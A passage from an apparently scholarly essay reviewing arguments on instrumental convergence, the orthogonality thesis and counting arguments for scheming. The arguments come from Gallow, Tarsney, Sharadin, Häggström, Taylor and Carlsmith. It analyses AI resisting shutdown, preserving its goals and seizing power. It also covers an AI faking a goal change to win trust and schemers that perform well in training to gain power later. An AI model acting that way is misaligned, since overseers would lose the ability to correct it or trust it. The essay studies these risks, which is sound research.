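Thorstad also accuses Turner and colleagues of shifting from one premise to another. A tendency to avoid shutdown helps explain why people might be unable to stop an AI that already wants to disempower humanity, but it doesn't show that an AI would want to do so. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, but give little argument for this. Power in their sense could equally help an agent save the whales. Even so, an AI that resists being switched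 off would be a serious problem whatever it wanted, because people would lose their main way of correcting mistakes.

### Sampling desires at random

Gallow asks what we could predict about an ideally rational agent, whom he calls Sia, in any decision at all. For every complete way the world could be, W, Sia has a degree of desire D(W). Gallow assumes that the number of worlds is finite and draws the degrees at random under three conditions:

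- The average degree of desire, μ, is the same for every world.
- Sia is as likely to desire a world to degree μ + x as to degree μ − x.
- Learning how much Sia desires some worlds gives no information about how much it desires the others.

Sia then chooses the act A with the highest expected utility, Σ D(W)·P_A(W), where P_A(W) is the probability of W if Sia does A.

Gallow begins with the result, mentioned earlier, that whenever two acts differ in their expected consequences, infinitely many desires favour each of them. He calls this a warm-up exercise because instrumental convergence is a claim about probability.

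The probabilistic results start with pairs of acts. Under Gallow's three conditions, Sia is exactly as likely to prefer A to B as to prefer B to A, whatever the acts are. With three or more acts, some can still be more likely than others to come out on top. He therefore counts an act as convergent, in a weak sense, if Sia has a better than 1/n chance of choosing it from n acts. (He also proves that every act has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance, which is 25% for three acts, provided that the worlds are described in enough detail to include the choice itself.)

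He finds three biases with this test. The first is that Sia is biased towards acts that leave less to chance, which also requires the desires to follow the same normal distribution (a bell curve) for every world. Suppose one act leads to a single world for certain, and two others each give an even chance of two worlds. The average of two random desires is usually less extreme than a single one, so the certain act is more often the best of the three and also more often the worst. It is best about 37% of the time, and each of the others about 32%.

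Sia is also biased towards choices that allow more choices later. If Sia is offered ten prizes, one a day, and taking one ends the game, it takes the first only if it wants that prize more than the other nine, so it waits with probability 9/10. Gallow shows that a bias of this kind exists both for agents that commit to a plan at the start and for agents that decide afresh at each stage while predicting their own later choices.

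The remaining bias is towards keeping the same desires, which was on Bostrom's list. Suppose Sia can either keep its desires and then choose between a and b, or adopt new desires that will make it choose a. Two of the three possible worlds are ones where it keeps its desires. If the values Sia assigns to the three worlds have the same distribution, it keeps its desires with probability 2/3, as in the robot example. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Gallow's calculation is slightly different, since it concerns an agent that compares the two futures by its present desires and usually finds that keeping them offers more.

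He finds no general bias towards survival, intelligence, technology or resources. More intelligence might leave more to chance, because Sia can't foresee what it would choose afterwards. A preference for more choices doesn't always favour survival either. In one example, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. More plans begin with roulette, so a Sia with random goals will probably play. He also warns that a bias may be tiny. For example, people asked for a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but are unlikely to say either.

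When Gallow posted a draft on LessWrong, a commenter objected that most agents with random goals would start by gaining technology and resources if these gave them more control later. Gallow replied that there may be more plans that begin by gaining power, but that such plans may also leave more to chance, and he didn't know which bias would be stronger. He was confident only that, for any two complete plans, Sia is as likely to prefer the first as the second. The commenter answered that the relevant question is how likely Sia is to begin by improving its technology, not whether it prefers one complete plan to another.

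Suppose a robot has ten turns to move along a line and wants to finish at one particular position, which is equally likely to be any whole number from −90 to 90. It can move up to one unit each turn, or spend its first turn fetching a motor that lets it move up to ten units in each of the other nine. Without the motor it can reach only the 21 positions from −10 to 10, so it needs the motor for 160 of the 181 possible goals, or about 88%. The robot is therefore very likely to fetch the motor, even though each complete plan succeeds for exactly one goal in 181 and so none is more likely to succeed than another.

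The commenter also suggested a version without chance, where better technology makes each change ten times as large but doesn't add any moves, so neither of the biases Gallow mentioned applies. The disagreement is then about how values are distributed over histories. Gallow gives every complete history its own independent value, even if two histories differ only in their first move. In the commenter's version, equal numbers of histories follow each first move, so if all the values come from the same distribution, no first move has an advantage. Technology becomes attractive only if agents tend to value similar histories similarly, for instance because they care only about where they end up. Other commenters thought this more realistic than independence. They are probably right about most agents that anyone would build, but ignorance of an agent's goals isn't enough to justify the assumption.

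### Ranking options by power

Tarsney tries to assume less than Gallow and to cover more kinds of goal than Turner and colleagues. An agent moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events until it reaches one of at least three final outcomes. Its utility function gives each outcome a number from 0 to 1. Tarsney counts the function as random if it comes from a distribution with three features:

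- Symmetry: swapping utilities between outcomes makes no difference to their probability.
- Regularity: the distribution doesn't exclude any region of possible utility functions.
- Non-uniformity: the agent almost certainly doesn't value all the outcomes equally.

He doesn't require the utilities of different outcomes to be independent. A way of ranking options is weakly convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked of two options as the lower-ranked one, strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the higher-ranked one, and absolutely convergent if the agent is almost certain to. Each condition must hold for every distribution with the three features.

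Tarsney counts an agent as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of lotteries, which are assignments of probabilities to outcomes. He gives four precise definitions of "wider".

| Sense of power | When option X gives more power than option Y | Which option a random agent chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | X offers every lottery that Y offers, and more | More likely X |
| Interiority | X extends Y's range of lotteries in every direction | Almost certainly X |
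| Permuted inclusion | X offers a copy of Y's lotteries with the outcomes swapped around, and more | X at least as likely as Y |
| Permuted interiority | X extends such a copy in every direction | More likely X |

Permuted inclusion doesn't guarantee that an option is more likely to be chosen. Suppose option Y gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Option X lets the agent choose between two lotteries. The first swaps Y's probabilities for outcomes 1 and 2, giving 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, and the second gives 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Outcome 3 has the same probability in every lottery, so the agent chooses Y if it prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 and X if it prefers outcome 2. This would also be true if X included only the first lottery, so the second doesn't make X any more likely to be chosen.

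These results support several items on Bostrom's list, with some idealisation. An agent that survives could usually do nothing and get the same lottery it would get if destroyed, so survival gives it more power by inclusion. Free information can't reduce an agent's power, because the agent can always ignore it. If money or energy makes an agent better at achieving anything at all, acquiring it gives more power by interiority. Every agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes would then accept some small risk to get it.

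Real choices rarely fit these definitions, because each option usually closes off something that another leaves open. Tarsney proves that a more flexible measure of power cannot rank every pair of options and still predict what agents with random goals will do.

Suppose an agent faces ten possible outcomes and can choose either a veto or a boost. With the veto, it rules out one outcome of its choice, and the other nine become equally likely. With the boost, it raises the probability of one outcome of its choice to 1/4, and each of the others has probability 1/12. If the agent is easy to please and values nine outcomes at 1 and one at 0, the veto is worth 1 and the boost 11/12. If it is hard to please and values one outcome at 1 and nine at 0, the veto is worth 1/9 and the boost 1/4. A distribution can satisfy all three conditions, including symmetry, whether it makes nearly every agent easy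 to please or nearly every agent hard to please, so we can't say which option a random agent would prefer without knowing more about the distribution.

An agent's behavior is easier to predict when it could gain absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, because no other option could serve its goals better, whatever they were. Near-absolute power is nearly as attractive, so Tarsney thinks it would tempt most agents unless pursuing it required large sacrifices or they already had very good prospects. In a world more like ours, where even the most powerful people have many rivals and seeking power is risky, he thinks instrumental convergence might be of rather little help in predicting what agents will do.

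Tarsney leaves most of the numbers to future research, but a simple case gives some idea of the effect of risk. An agent can accept outcome A for certain or try to seize power. The attempt succeeds with probability p, and the agent can then choose from n other outcomes. If the attempt fails, the agent gets the worst possible outcome, worth 0. If the utilities of A and the n other outcomes are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1, the agent makes the attempt with probability

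p · n/(n + 1).

With p = 1 and n = 2, the probability that this agent tries to seize power is 2/3, as it was for the robot. With 99 outcomes, it is 49.5% if the chance of success is 50%, and 9.9% if the chance of success is 10%. It is never higher than the chance of success, however many outcomes power would offer.

An agent can also have power in Tarsney's sense without taking any away from others. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would give way to anyone who asked for a particular topping, each has absolute power over the pizza. Agents that want different things and refuse to give way are more likely to compete, but Tarsney hasn't worked out when a random agent would have reason to disempower others.

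### What it takes to promote a goal

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, the philosopher Sharadin objects to an earlier step in Bostrom's argument. An agent has an instrumental reason to do something if doing so promotes one of its goals. The argument therefore needs the premise that acquiring extreme amounts of resources promotes almost any goal, and Sharadin asks what "promotes" means.

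An action seems to promote a goal if it makes the goal more likely, but this definition needs a baseline for comparison, and two possible baselines give the wrong result. The first is doing nothing. If a job applicant will be hired only by doing nothing, then doing nothing clearly promotes the applicant's goal, but it can't make success more likely than doing nothing does. The second is not doing the action. Suppose a letter to the head of department would guarantee the job, and an applicant who didn't send it would write to the dean, with the same result. The letter to the head of department then promotes the goal without raising its probability.

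Sharadin's solution is to always compare two particular actions. Writing to the head of department promotes the goal compared with writing to the college president, who would refuse, but not compared with writing to the dean.

This makes Bostrom's conclusion less alarming. A man called Brett is more likely to achieve almost any goal if he eats people than if he eats poison, but that is no reason to fear him unless he is likely to face that choice. Similarly, an agent is more likely to achieve almost any goal with extreme resources than with none, but it will rarely have only those two options. It would be more worrying if extreme resources were also better than moderate ones for almost any goal. Sharadin says they are not, because someone who wants a stick of gum from the corner shop is just as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million.

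He also considers the view that an action promotes a goal if it makes the world match the goal more closely. If an agent's goal is to count all the sand, each grain it counts does this. Gaining an extra million dollars doesn't make the world match a goal more closely unless the goal involves money.

A defender of Bostrom could answer that goals such as calculating the digits of pi can never be completed, so more resources would always help. Sharadin replies that nobody has shown that most possible goals are like this. He adds that even if an agent would be better off with more resources, it may not be better off pursuing them, since an attempt to acquire extreme resources could fail disastrously.

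His demand for explicit alternatives is reasonable, but Gallow's and Tarsney's formal results already meet it. They compare the expected utility of particular options, so they don't need a separate account of promotion. The gum example also depends on a particular way of weighing goals. Someone who wants only gum is indifferent between all the worlds in which they get it, and such a tie has probability zero under Gallow's distribution. If we instead weigh goals by how easily we can describe them, modest goals like this may be common. An estimate of how many agents would want extreme resources again depends on how we weigh goals.

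### From random goals to real ones

All these theorems are conditional. If an agent's desires have a certain distribution and it faces a certain kind of choice, then it is more likely to do one thing than another. The proofs don't show that any real agent's desires have that distribution, just as calculating the odds for fair dice doesn't show that a particular pair is fair.

Gallow reasons that anyone who accepts the orthogonality thesis should choose a probability distribution over desires that doesn't favor any particular ones. But the thesis is only a claim about what is possible, so it is compatible with any distribution. Tarsney says he has given no reason to think that the goals of future AIs will be anything close to random.

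Thorstad's remaining objection is to the swaps that Turner and colleagues use to define "most". If an agent values shutdown more than anything else, most ways of rearranging its values would make it avoid shutdown, but this matters only if the agent could easily have had one of those other sets of values. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values he assigns to the two acts gives the opposite preference, but it doesn't follow that he nearly became a robber. If we added blackmail and murder to the list of options, most rearrangements would favour a crime, but he would be no more likely to commit one.

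Thorstad also argues that a superintelligence with imperfect training could still reliably conclude that shutting itself down was better than disempowering humanity. This claim also needs evidence, because an agent might understand that people would prefer it to shut down without caring what they prefer. Thorstad's objection removes a reason to expect most agents to resist shutdown, but it doesn't show that they will accept it.

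Optimal policies also differ from the policies that real systems learn. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's thesis, uses optimal policies to represent highly intelligent agents and covers learned policies in a separate chapter. A learned policy might not be optimal for any simple reward function, and developers choose the rewards they train with.

To apply the theorems, we would have to estimate how often real agents get their goals roughly as the theorems assume. Suppose there is a 90% chance that training gives the robot a goal that favours switching itself off, and a 10% chance that it gives the robot a random goal. The robot then stays on with probability 0.1 × 2/3, or about 6.7%. If training instead tended to produce robots that valued staying on for its own sake, the probability could be higher than 2/3. Only the 2/3 comes from the theorem, and the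 other figures depend on how people build the robot.

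## Whether greater intelligence changes which goals are likely

How likely an agent is to have some goal might also depend on how intelligent it is. The orthogonality thesis allows for this, because highly intelligent agents could be capable of having almost any goal and still mostly want the same few things. People who argue for a link between intelligence and goals may have any of three claims in mind:

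- Exclusion: no highly intelligent agent can have certain goals.
- Drift: agents with certain goals tend to lose them as they become more intelligent.
- Convergence: nearly all highly intelligent agents end up with the same goal, or with one of a few.

Exclusion contradicts the possibility claim, unless it covers only a few odd goals such as the desire to be stupid. Exclusion might hardly affect which goals are likely, since perhaps nobody would have built agents with the excluded goals anyway. Drift contradicts only independence, because it makes P(G | I) fall as I rises. Convergence also contradicts only independence, as long as "nearly all" doesn't become "all".

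Suppose that half of a large group of AIs want to make paperclips. Each time the group's intelligence doubles, 10% of the paperclip makers switch to another goal and 1% of the others switch to paperclips. After ten doublings, about 22% of the group want paperclips, and the share settles at one in eleven. If none of the others switch to paperclips, the share keeps falling and is about 0.3% after 50 doublings. In that case the group drifts until it converges on other goals, but a highly intelligent paperclip maker is still possible at every stage.

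In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) describes an agent's changing goal as a path through the space of possible goals. A path could end almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is right, but all paths end at the same point if every intelligent agent adopts the one true morality. There could also be a moderate number of end points, in which case designers would need to give an AI an initial goal that leads to a good one.

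### Wei Dai's argument from philosophical ability

In the comments on Armstrong's 2012 draft, the computer engineer Wei Dai described one way that agents could converge on the same goal. An AI might need philosophical ability, meaning skill at solving problems that are confusing and hard to formalise, to improve itself beyond a certain level. If that ability led every agent to decide that the same goal was right, every agent beyond that level would have that goal. Dai thought nobody knew enough about philosophical reasoning to dismiss this as very unlikely.

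Armstrong replied that nobody knew enough to call it likely either. He also asked what the word "philosophical" added to the argument. Replacing it with "mathematical" leaves the argument's form unchanged, but it is hard to see why mathematical ability would give every agent the same goal.

Dai answered that humans use philosophy both to improve their theories of decision-making and to choose their goals, while animals and the narrow AIs of the time did neither. The same ability might underlie both uses. Philosophers also tend to dislike arbitrariness, and an ideal philosopher might conclude that every goal except gaining pleasure and avoiding pain is arbitrary.

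This is weak evidence, because humans are the only species known to have either habit. Another commenter suggested that people philosophise about their goals because they can't see them clearly, whereas an agent that knew it wanted paperclips wouldn't get more of them by making its goal less arbitrary. Dai didn't dispute this, but thought such an agent would also never revise its decision theory for philosophical reasons, which might limit its power.

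The commenter's counterexample was Newcomb's problem. An agent can take a closed box alone or also take an open box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box only if it predicted that the agent would leave the open one. An agent that considers only what its choice can cause takes both boxes, and usually finds the closed one empty. But if it hears about the test before the predictor acts, it has a practical reason to rewrite itself as an agent that takes only the closed box. It can therefore improve its decision theory without questioning its goal. Dai replied that the rewritten agent would still do worse than one with the right theory, because it couldn't cooperate indirectly with agents that lived before the change. That would be a handicap in some unusual situations, but it wouldn't stop paperclip makers from becoming superintelligent.

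### Whether intelligence would reveal that some aims are worthless

A more direct argument for a correlation between intelligence and goals starts from Parfit's hedonist, who doesn't mind future pain if it falls on a Tuesday. If he were fully rational, he would see that the day of the week makes no difference to how bad a pain is. In the same way, a mind far more intelligent than any human would see that pleasure is worth having and paperclips are not, and would change its aims. Such a mind would have discovered difficult truths of mathematics and logic, so it would presumably discover truths about value too. Being able to imagine a genius who wants only paperclips doesn't show that a superintelligence is likely to have that goal, because we can also easily imagine a genius who rejects the theory of evolution, and we don't expect a superintelligence to reject it.

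Imagination is a poor guide to what is likely. But an agent that rejects evolution will make bad predictions about bacteria, which could get in the way of whatever it wants, while an agent that wants paperclips needn't make any bad predictions. Parfit's hedonist doesn't either, since he knows how much the pain will hurt, that he will be the one who feels it, and that Tuesday is only a label on a calendar. He has no false belief of this kind for greater intelligence to correct. Reflection might make his values more consistent, but there may be many consistent sets of values, and the one he reaches could depend on the values he starts with.

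The argument needs three controversial claims: that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and that any such agent that learns them will act on them. Häggström calls this a "tall order". In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung cites a 2020 survey of philosophers. Among specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is, 65% accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths. Only 41% accepted or leaned towards moral internalism, the view that moral judgements necessarily motivate the people who make them. If the two views were unrelated, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the real overlap is probably smaller.

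Even a strong form of internalism may not rule out a superintelligence that acts immorally. Internalists don't usually deny that a professor of moral philosophy could write excellent papers about right and wrong but feel no motivation to do what is right. They say that such a professor isn't making genuine moral judgements, perhaps because he uses words such as "ought" without fully meaning them. Dung points out that they could say the same of a superintelligence that declares killing wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips.

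The philosopher Peter Railton suggests that learning to respond to the moral features of a situation and learning to respond to its other features may depend on each other, so that removing one ability would damage the other. He cites evidence of cognitive deficits in psychopaths. Dung replies that a superintelligence could reason superbly about morality without caring about it. This is a good answer if responding to moral features means only recognising them. If it also means being moved by them, Dung has described only a possible exception, which can't refute a claim about how minds are likely to learn.

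Following the true morality might not keep people safe either. If the true morality is to maximize pleasure, a superintelligence that followed it might replace human brains with something that feels more pleasure per kilogram. Häggström takes this example from a 2014 book by Bostrom, who suggests leaving the Milky Way to humans and their descendants and converting the rest of the accessible universe to maximize pleasure.

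### Whether a general intelligence would question its goals

Müller and Cannon argue that a general intelligence could question its own goals. They imagine an AI whose goal is to win at the board game Go. In the usual story, it works out that it can't win if someone switches it off, and that killing everyone would improve its chances. This reasoning requires it to think about the world beyond the board. Müller and Cannon see no reason why it wouldn't then also consider whether some things matter more than winning at Go.

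A defender of the usual story could argue that the AI cannot reflect on its goals, that it can but never does, that it reflects without ever changing them, or that it changes them without acting on the new ones. Müller and Cannon find all four implausible, because people sometimes reflect on their goals, change them and act accordingly.

Häggström accepts that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goals, though he isn't sure how often it would. He defends the view that it would almost never change them as a result. A superintelligence whose goal is to make paperclips, for example, would need a standard for judging whether protecting ecosystems is a better goal. Its present standard is the number of paperclips, and switching goals would usually lead to fewer of them.

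He also responds to the example of the Go player. The AI can consider the claim that killing everyone has negative utility, but more intelligence makes an agent less likely to accept false claims. If "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, the claim is false. If it means more suffering than pleasure, the AI may accept the claim and still care only about Go.

The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the AI couldn't rise above such a narrow view. Häggström answered that if it did, paperclips could never have been its final goal. He later admitted that this answer is partly circular, since it assumes agents can have stable final goals of that kind.

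Human experience is some evidence for Müller and Cannon's view, but it is hard to extend to AI. People's final goals are often vague, so someone who seems to change goals may be working out what they wanted all along. Dung adds that people don't reason themselves out of their most basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, and an AI's final goal might be more like these. The human cases show that a general intelligence can revise its goals, while Häggström describes how one could avoid doing so. We can't infer from either what proportion of superintelligent agents would revise their goals, or what they would want afterwards.

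### Why an agent would protect its goals

Bostrom thinks keeping the same final goals is even more fundamental for an agent than survival. A program can copy itself, so an AI that aims to make paperclips may not need any particular copy to survive, as long as some copy keeps making them.

This reasoning assumes that the agent judges the future by what it wants now. Let V₀(s) be how much it currently values a state of the world s, Vₜ(s) how much it will value that state at a later time t, and sₜ the state of the world at that time. An agent that maximises

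Σₜ V₀(sₜ)

usually has reason to resist changes to its values. One that maximises

Σₜ Vₜ(sₜ)

would do best to adopt values that are very easy to satisfy, such as wanting everything to stay exactly as it is. A commenter draws this contrast in a LessWrong discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, and argues that people are likely to build agents of the self-protecting kind, because humans are roughly like that and nobody has a good plan for making very useful AIs that aren't.

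*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that an agent wouldn't be making a mistake if it gave up a goal. Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, but she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button. If she doesn't press it, she paints on the first day and stops on the second, when she no longer has the goal. On this view, she never fails to pursue a goal that she has at the time. A critic in the discussion replied that she does fail when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants the wall to be blue and chooses something that will prevent it. The critic seems right if her goal is about the wall, rather than about succeeding at whatever she happens to want. The paper accepts that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it, and doesn't predict that AIs will give theirs up.

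Armstrong argues against convergence on the grounds that agents have reason to protect their goals, so those goals would converge only if nearly all attempts to protect them failed. He also asks why these failures should all produce the same goals. Accidents and faulty work could just as easily leave AIs with a wider range of goals than anyone intended.

His argument is a serious problem for the claim that every superintelligence converges. It is a weaker objection to drift, which requires only that some goals are harder to preserve than others. If builders succeed 30% of the time with one goal and 90% of the time with another, intelligence and goals will be correlated, even though most goals may be achievable. An agent also has to know what its goal is before it can protect it, so the goal could drift while the agent is still too confused or too weak to notice.

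### Changing a goal to win trust

An agent may sometimes serve its present goal best by replacing it. Bostrom gives four situations in which this can happen: others can see the agent's goals and treat it accordingly, others care what its goals are, the agent itself wants to have different goals, or storing part of its goal takes more resources than that part is worth. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) concentrates on how other agents would respond.

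In one example, Alice can be nice or mean to an AI. To add some numbers, suppose the AI can make 100 extra paperclips if she is nice and none if she is mean, and that rewarding her would mean making 30 fewer. The AI promises to reward her if she is nice. But once she has been nice, it would make 70 extra paperclips by keeping its promise and 100 by breaking it, so it would break the promise. Alice foresees this and is mean, so the AI makes no extra paperclips.

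Now suppose the AI first adds a term to its utility function that subtracts 50 for any broken promise, and lets Alice inspect the change. After she has been nice, keeping the promise is worth 70 to the AI and breaking it is worth 100 − 50 = 50. Alice can now trust the AI, so she is nice, and the AI makes 70 paperclips instead of none. Modifying its goal therefore serves the AI's original goal better than leaving it unchanged.

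The change benefits the AI only if it cares how Alice treats it and she can see at least part of its utility function. The AI would do even better by convincingly faking the change, because it would then get all 100 paperclips, so Alice has reason to ask for evidence that is hard to fake.

Miller and colleagues distinguish a strong orthogonality thesis from a weak one. The strong thesis is that more or less any pair of goal and intelligence is compatible in any environment. The weak thesis is that for more or less any pair, there is some environment where the two are compatible. (Yudkowsky's strong and weak forms instead concern whether a goal makes an agent less efficient.) The example with Alice counts only against the strong thesis, because an AI with no powerful rivals wouldn't need her trust and could keep its original goal.

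They expect the AI's goal to depend on its intelligence because a more intelligent AI would understand game theory better. But the effect might not always go in the same direction. As an AI became more intelligent, it could at first fail to see the advantage of changing its goal, then see it, and later become powerful enough to ignore or deceive Alice.

An AI can also end up working against its original goal through a series of changes that each look good by the goal it has at the time. Imagine that a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and each adopts a new goal that gives equal weight to both products. They then meet a powerful AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt the same values. They agree, because the extra thumbtacks would outweigh the loss of every paperclip. The former paperclip maximiser now wants to destroy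 paperclips. Miller and colleagues suggest that, when it first changed its goal, it could also have resolved never to make a later change that was bad for its original goal. But potential allies might then trust its new goal less.

They also describe extreme competition, in which many equally advanced AIs can barely survive. Each AI gives a fraction p of the weight in its utility function to influencing other agents, and a higher p gets it more resources. Unless the AIs agree on a limit, competition pushes p towards one, and little is left of their original goals. The AIs might all end up with nearly the same goal, unless the best goal depends on what the others want. For example, if aggressive AIs do well against passive ones but ruin each other, both kinds will survive.

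### Taylor's middle position

In *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024), Jessica Taylor argues that goals are neither independent of intelligence nor fixed by it. She doubts that agents divide neatly into beliefs, which improve as they learn, and values, which stay the same.

Goals and intelligence are not completely independent. An animal that can't do mathematics won't value elegant proofs, so the probability of wanting them must rise from zero at some level of intelligence. But this is little evidence about whether a superintelligence would still want simple things.

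Another link comes from the concepts an agent uses to describe what it wants. An AI that wanted to send as many souls as possible to heaven would have a problem if it learned there was no heaven. Paperclips exist, but they are not among the basic objects of physics, so the AI would need to decide which arrangements of matter count as paperclips. Taylor knows of no satisfactory general method for translating an old goal into new concepts, and thinks any translation may distort it. Wei Dai replied in the comments that the lack of a known method is very weak evidence that none exists. Some goals are also easier to translate than others. People still knew what a paperclip was after learning that steel is made of atoms, though an agent that rearranged whole galaxies might meet harder cases.

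Taylor also argues that the same behaviour can come from different combinations of beliefs and values. Suppose someone thinks that rain and dry weather are equally likely. Carrying an umbrella is worth 6 to her in rain and 4 in dry weather, and leaving it at home is worth 0 and 8. The expected values are 5 and 4, so she carries it. Now double the weight she gives to rain, which raises its probability to 2/3, and halve all her values for rainy days. The expected values become

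- with the umbrella: 2/3 × 3 + 1/3 × 4 = 10/3
- without it: 2/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 8 = 8/3.

She still prefers the umbrella, in the same ratio of five to four. The same adjustment leaves all her other choices unchanged, so we can't work out from her behaviour which set of beliefs and values she has. Taylor infers that if intelligence changes beliefs, it probably changes values as well, though she considers this one of her weaker arguments. The ambiguity also limits only what an observer can learn from behaviour, so an AI might still store its goal separately from its beliefs and never alter it.

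Taylor guesses that intelligence and values are about 3 degrees apart, which is nearly full convergence, but admits it is unclear what question this answers. A commenter suggested 60 degrees. In statistics, the correlation between two quantities is the cosine of their angle, so 3 degrees would mean a correlation of 0.999 and 60 degrees a correlation of 0.5. But goals don't lie on a single numerical scale, so nobody can calculate such a figure without first choosing something to measure, such as how much an agent cares about human welfare.

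### What each side would have to show

Let I now stand for high intelligence. By Bayes's rule,

P(G | I) / P(not G | I) = [P(G) / P(not G)] × [P(I | G) / P(I | not G)].

The last ratio compares how often agents with goal G are highly intelligent with how often other agents are. Anyone who claims that intelligence and goals are independent has to show that this ratio equals 1 for every goal. The possibility of a highly intelligent paperclip maximiser doesn't establish this, and neither does the failure to find a convincing reason for a correlation.

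Someone who believes in a correlation should name a goal and explain why agents with that goal are more or less likely than others to be highly intelligent. Dung asks critics of the orthogonality thesis to show that certain abilities require certain final goals. That is a fair demand of someone who claims that high intelligence rules out some goals, but a correlation requires much less. If 10% of all agents care about human welfare, and such agents are three times as likely as others to be highly intelligent, then 25% of highly intelligent agents care about it. For that share to reach 99%, which would count as convergence, they would have to be 891 times as likely.

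A correlation between intelligence and goals also wouldn't by itself show that intelligence changes goals. Suppose one company builds 90 highly intelligent AIs and 10 less intelligent ones, and another builds 10 highly intelligent AIs and 90 less intelligent ones. At both levels of intelligence, 80% of the first company's AIs and 20% of the second's want to help people. Overall, 74% of the highly intelligent AIs want to help, compared with 26% of the others, even though intelligence makes no difference within either company. To detect an effect of intelligence, we would have to compare agents that are otherwise alike, or follow the same agents as they become more capable.

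Which goals are likely also depends on an agent's environment. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Beliefs are chosen to serve goals* suggests asking how probable a set of values is given an agent's environment and development. Agents whose whole world consisted of repeated games that rewarded cooperation, for instance, might converge on valuing it. The quantity to estimate is then P(G | I, E), where E is the agent's environment and development.

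*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) lists evidence that could settle part of the dispute. Its author expects agents with narrow goals to lose them, partly because it takes effort for an agent to keep translating an idea like "paperclip" into its changing picture of the world. The author would be less confident if increasingly capable models kept their exact training goals while their concepts changed, or if AIs that could modify themselves protected whatever goals they started with.

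The argument that AI is dangerous depends mainly on one goal, concern for human welfare. It doesn't require goals to be independent of intelligence, because it is compatible with any correlation that leaves P(care about people | I) low. Anyone reassured by convergence has to show that this probability rises with intelligence. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* predicts that successful agents will increasingly value intelligence itself, but its author doesn't expect them to care about people.

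## Counting arguments about trained neural networks

An agent's goals may also depend on how people make it. Nearly every capable AI today is a neural network, which starts with random parameters. A training method called gradient descent then changes the parameters in many small steps, each meant to improve the network's score on examples or tasks.

Gyges points out that a large network with random parameters outputs either nothing or noise. A random draw from all possible networks would therefore almost never be a mind, friendly or hostile. Developers also start from existing systems, so new systems tend to resemble earlier ones. People produce most of the training data.

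A counting argument can allow for all this by counting only the networks that do well in training. The claim is then that most of these networks have goals nobody intended. As Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) explains, this version answers the objection that developers, like the locksmiths in the earlier example, don't choose at random, because it includes only networks that training hasn't ruled out.

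### Many ways to do well in training

The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) makes a broad version of the argument, which is that an AI might pursue unintended ends because there are many ways to perform well in training. An AI that has learned to paint a barn red might care about red barns, or it might like moving its arm in smooth patterns, getting approving looks or seeing bright colours. Most likely it would have a mixture of such preferences. These preferences all produce a red barn in training, but they could lead to very different behaviour if the AI became much more intelligent or gained control over its surroundings.

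The supplement's main evidence is human evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes but left them with other priorities. In an informal poll of more than 1,500 people, only about 51% said they would pay a dollar for a million children to be born with one of their chromosomes. This is genetically like having about 21,700 children. The supplement warns against taking the poll too seriously, partly because the imaginary offer came from "a shady superbeing".

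Evolution selected for genetic fitness and produced minds with other aims. But, as Carlsmith notes, people had no concept of genetic fitness for most of human history, so they couldn't have come to want it. A network trained on human writing, by contrast, has concepts of most things its developers might want it to value.

### Carlsmith's two arguments about schemers

A narrower version concerns schemers, models that behave well in training because doing so serves a goal their trainers did not intend. Suppose that developers reward a model for collecting gold coins during each episode, the stretch of activity that training scores. Carlsmith describes four kinds of model that would score highly:

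- a model that wants gold coins in the current episode
- a model that wants something that always goes with them in training, such as gold objects, if every gold object happens to be a coin
- a model that wants the reward itself
- a schemer, which wants something in the longer term and collects coins as part of a plan to gain power later.

The first three kinds need fairly specific goals. A schemer could want paperclips, staples or happiness, as long as it wants them over a long enough period for the plan to work. If scheming is a good strategy, far more goals seem to lead to it than to the other three kinds, so we should expect training to produce a schemer unless we know of a reason it wouldn't.

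Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument. He doesn't fully trust it, because it treats every model that scores well as equally likely, when training might favour one class of models over another. Suppose a town has 100 Chinese restaurants, ten Mexican ones and one Thai one, and Bob ate at one of them. The chance that he ate Chinese food is 90% if every restaurant is equally likely, but 33% if every cuisine is. Someone who knows nothing about Bob's tastes might reasonably settle on a figure in between.

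The argument that persuades Carlsmith is of this in-between kind. There seem to be lots of ways for a model to become a schemer and still score well, so without a strong reason to think training avoids them, the possibility of scheming deserves substantial weight. He calls this the hazy counting argument and admits that it is "unprincipled and informal". He also wonders whether part of its appeal to him comes from spending time among people who take scheming seriously.

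Even if schemers far outnumber other possible models, this might not matter much. Carlsmith imagines 2^100 schemer-like goals for every other goal. If each step of training halved the number of schemers relative to other models, 100 steps would make the two equally common, and training a large model can take more than a million steps. But the ratio would fall only if schemers scored worse than other models or training disfavoured them in some other way.

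### A parody that predicts overfitting

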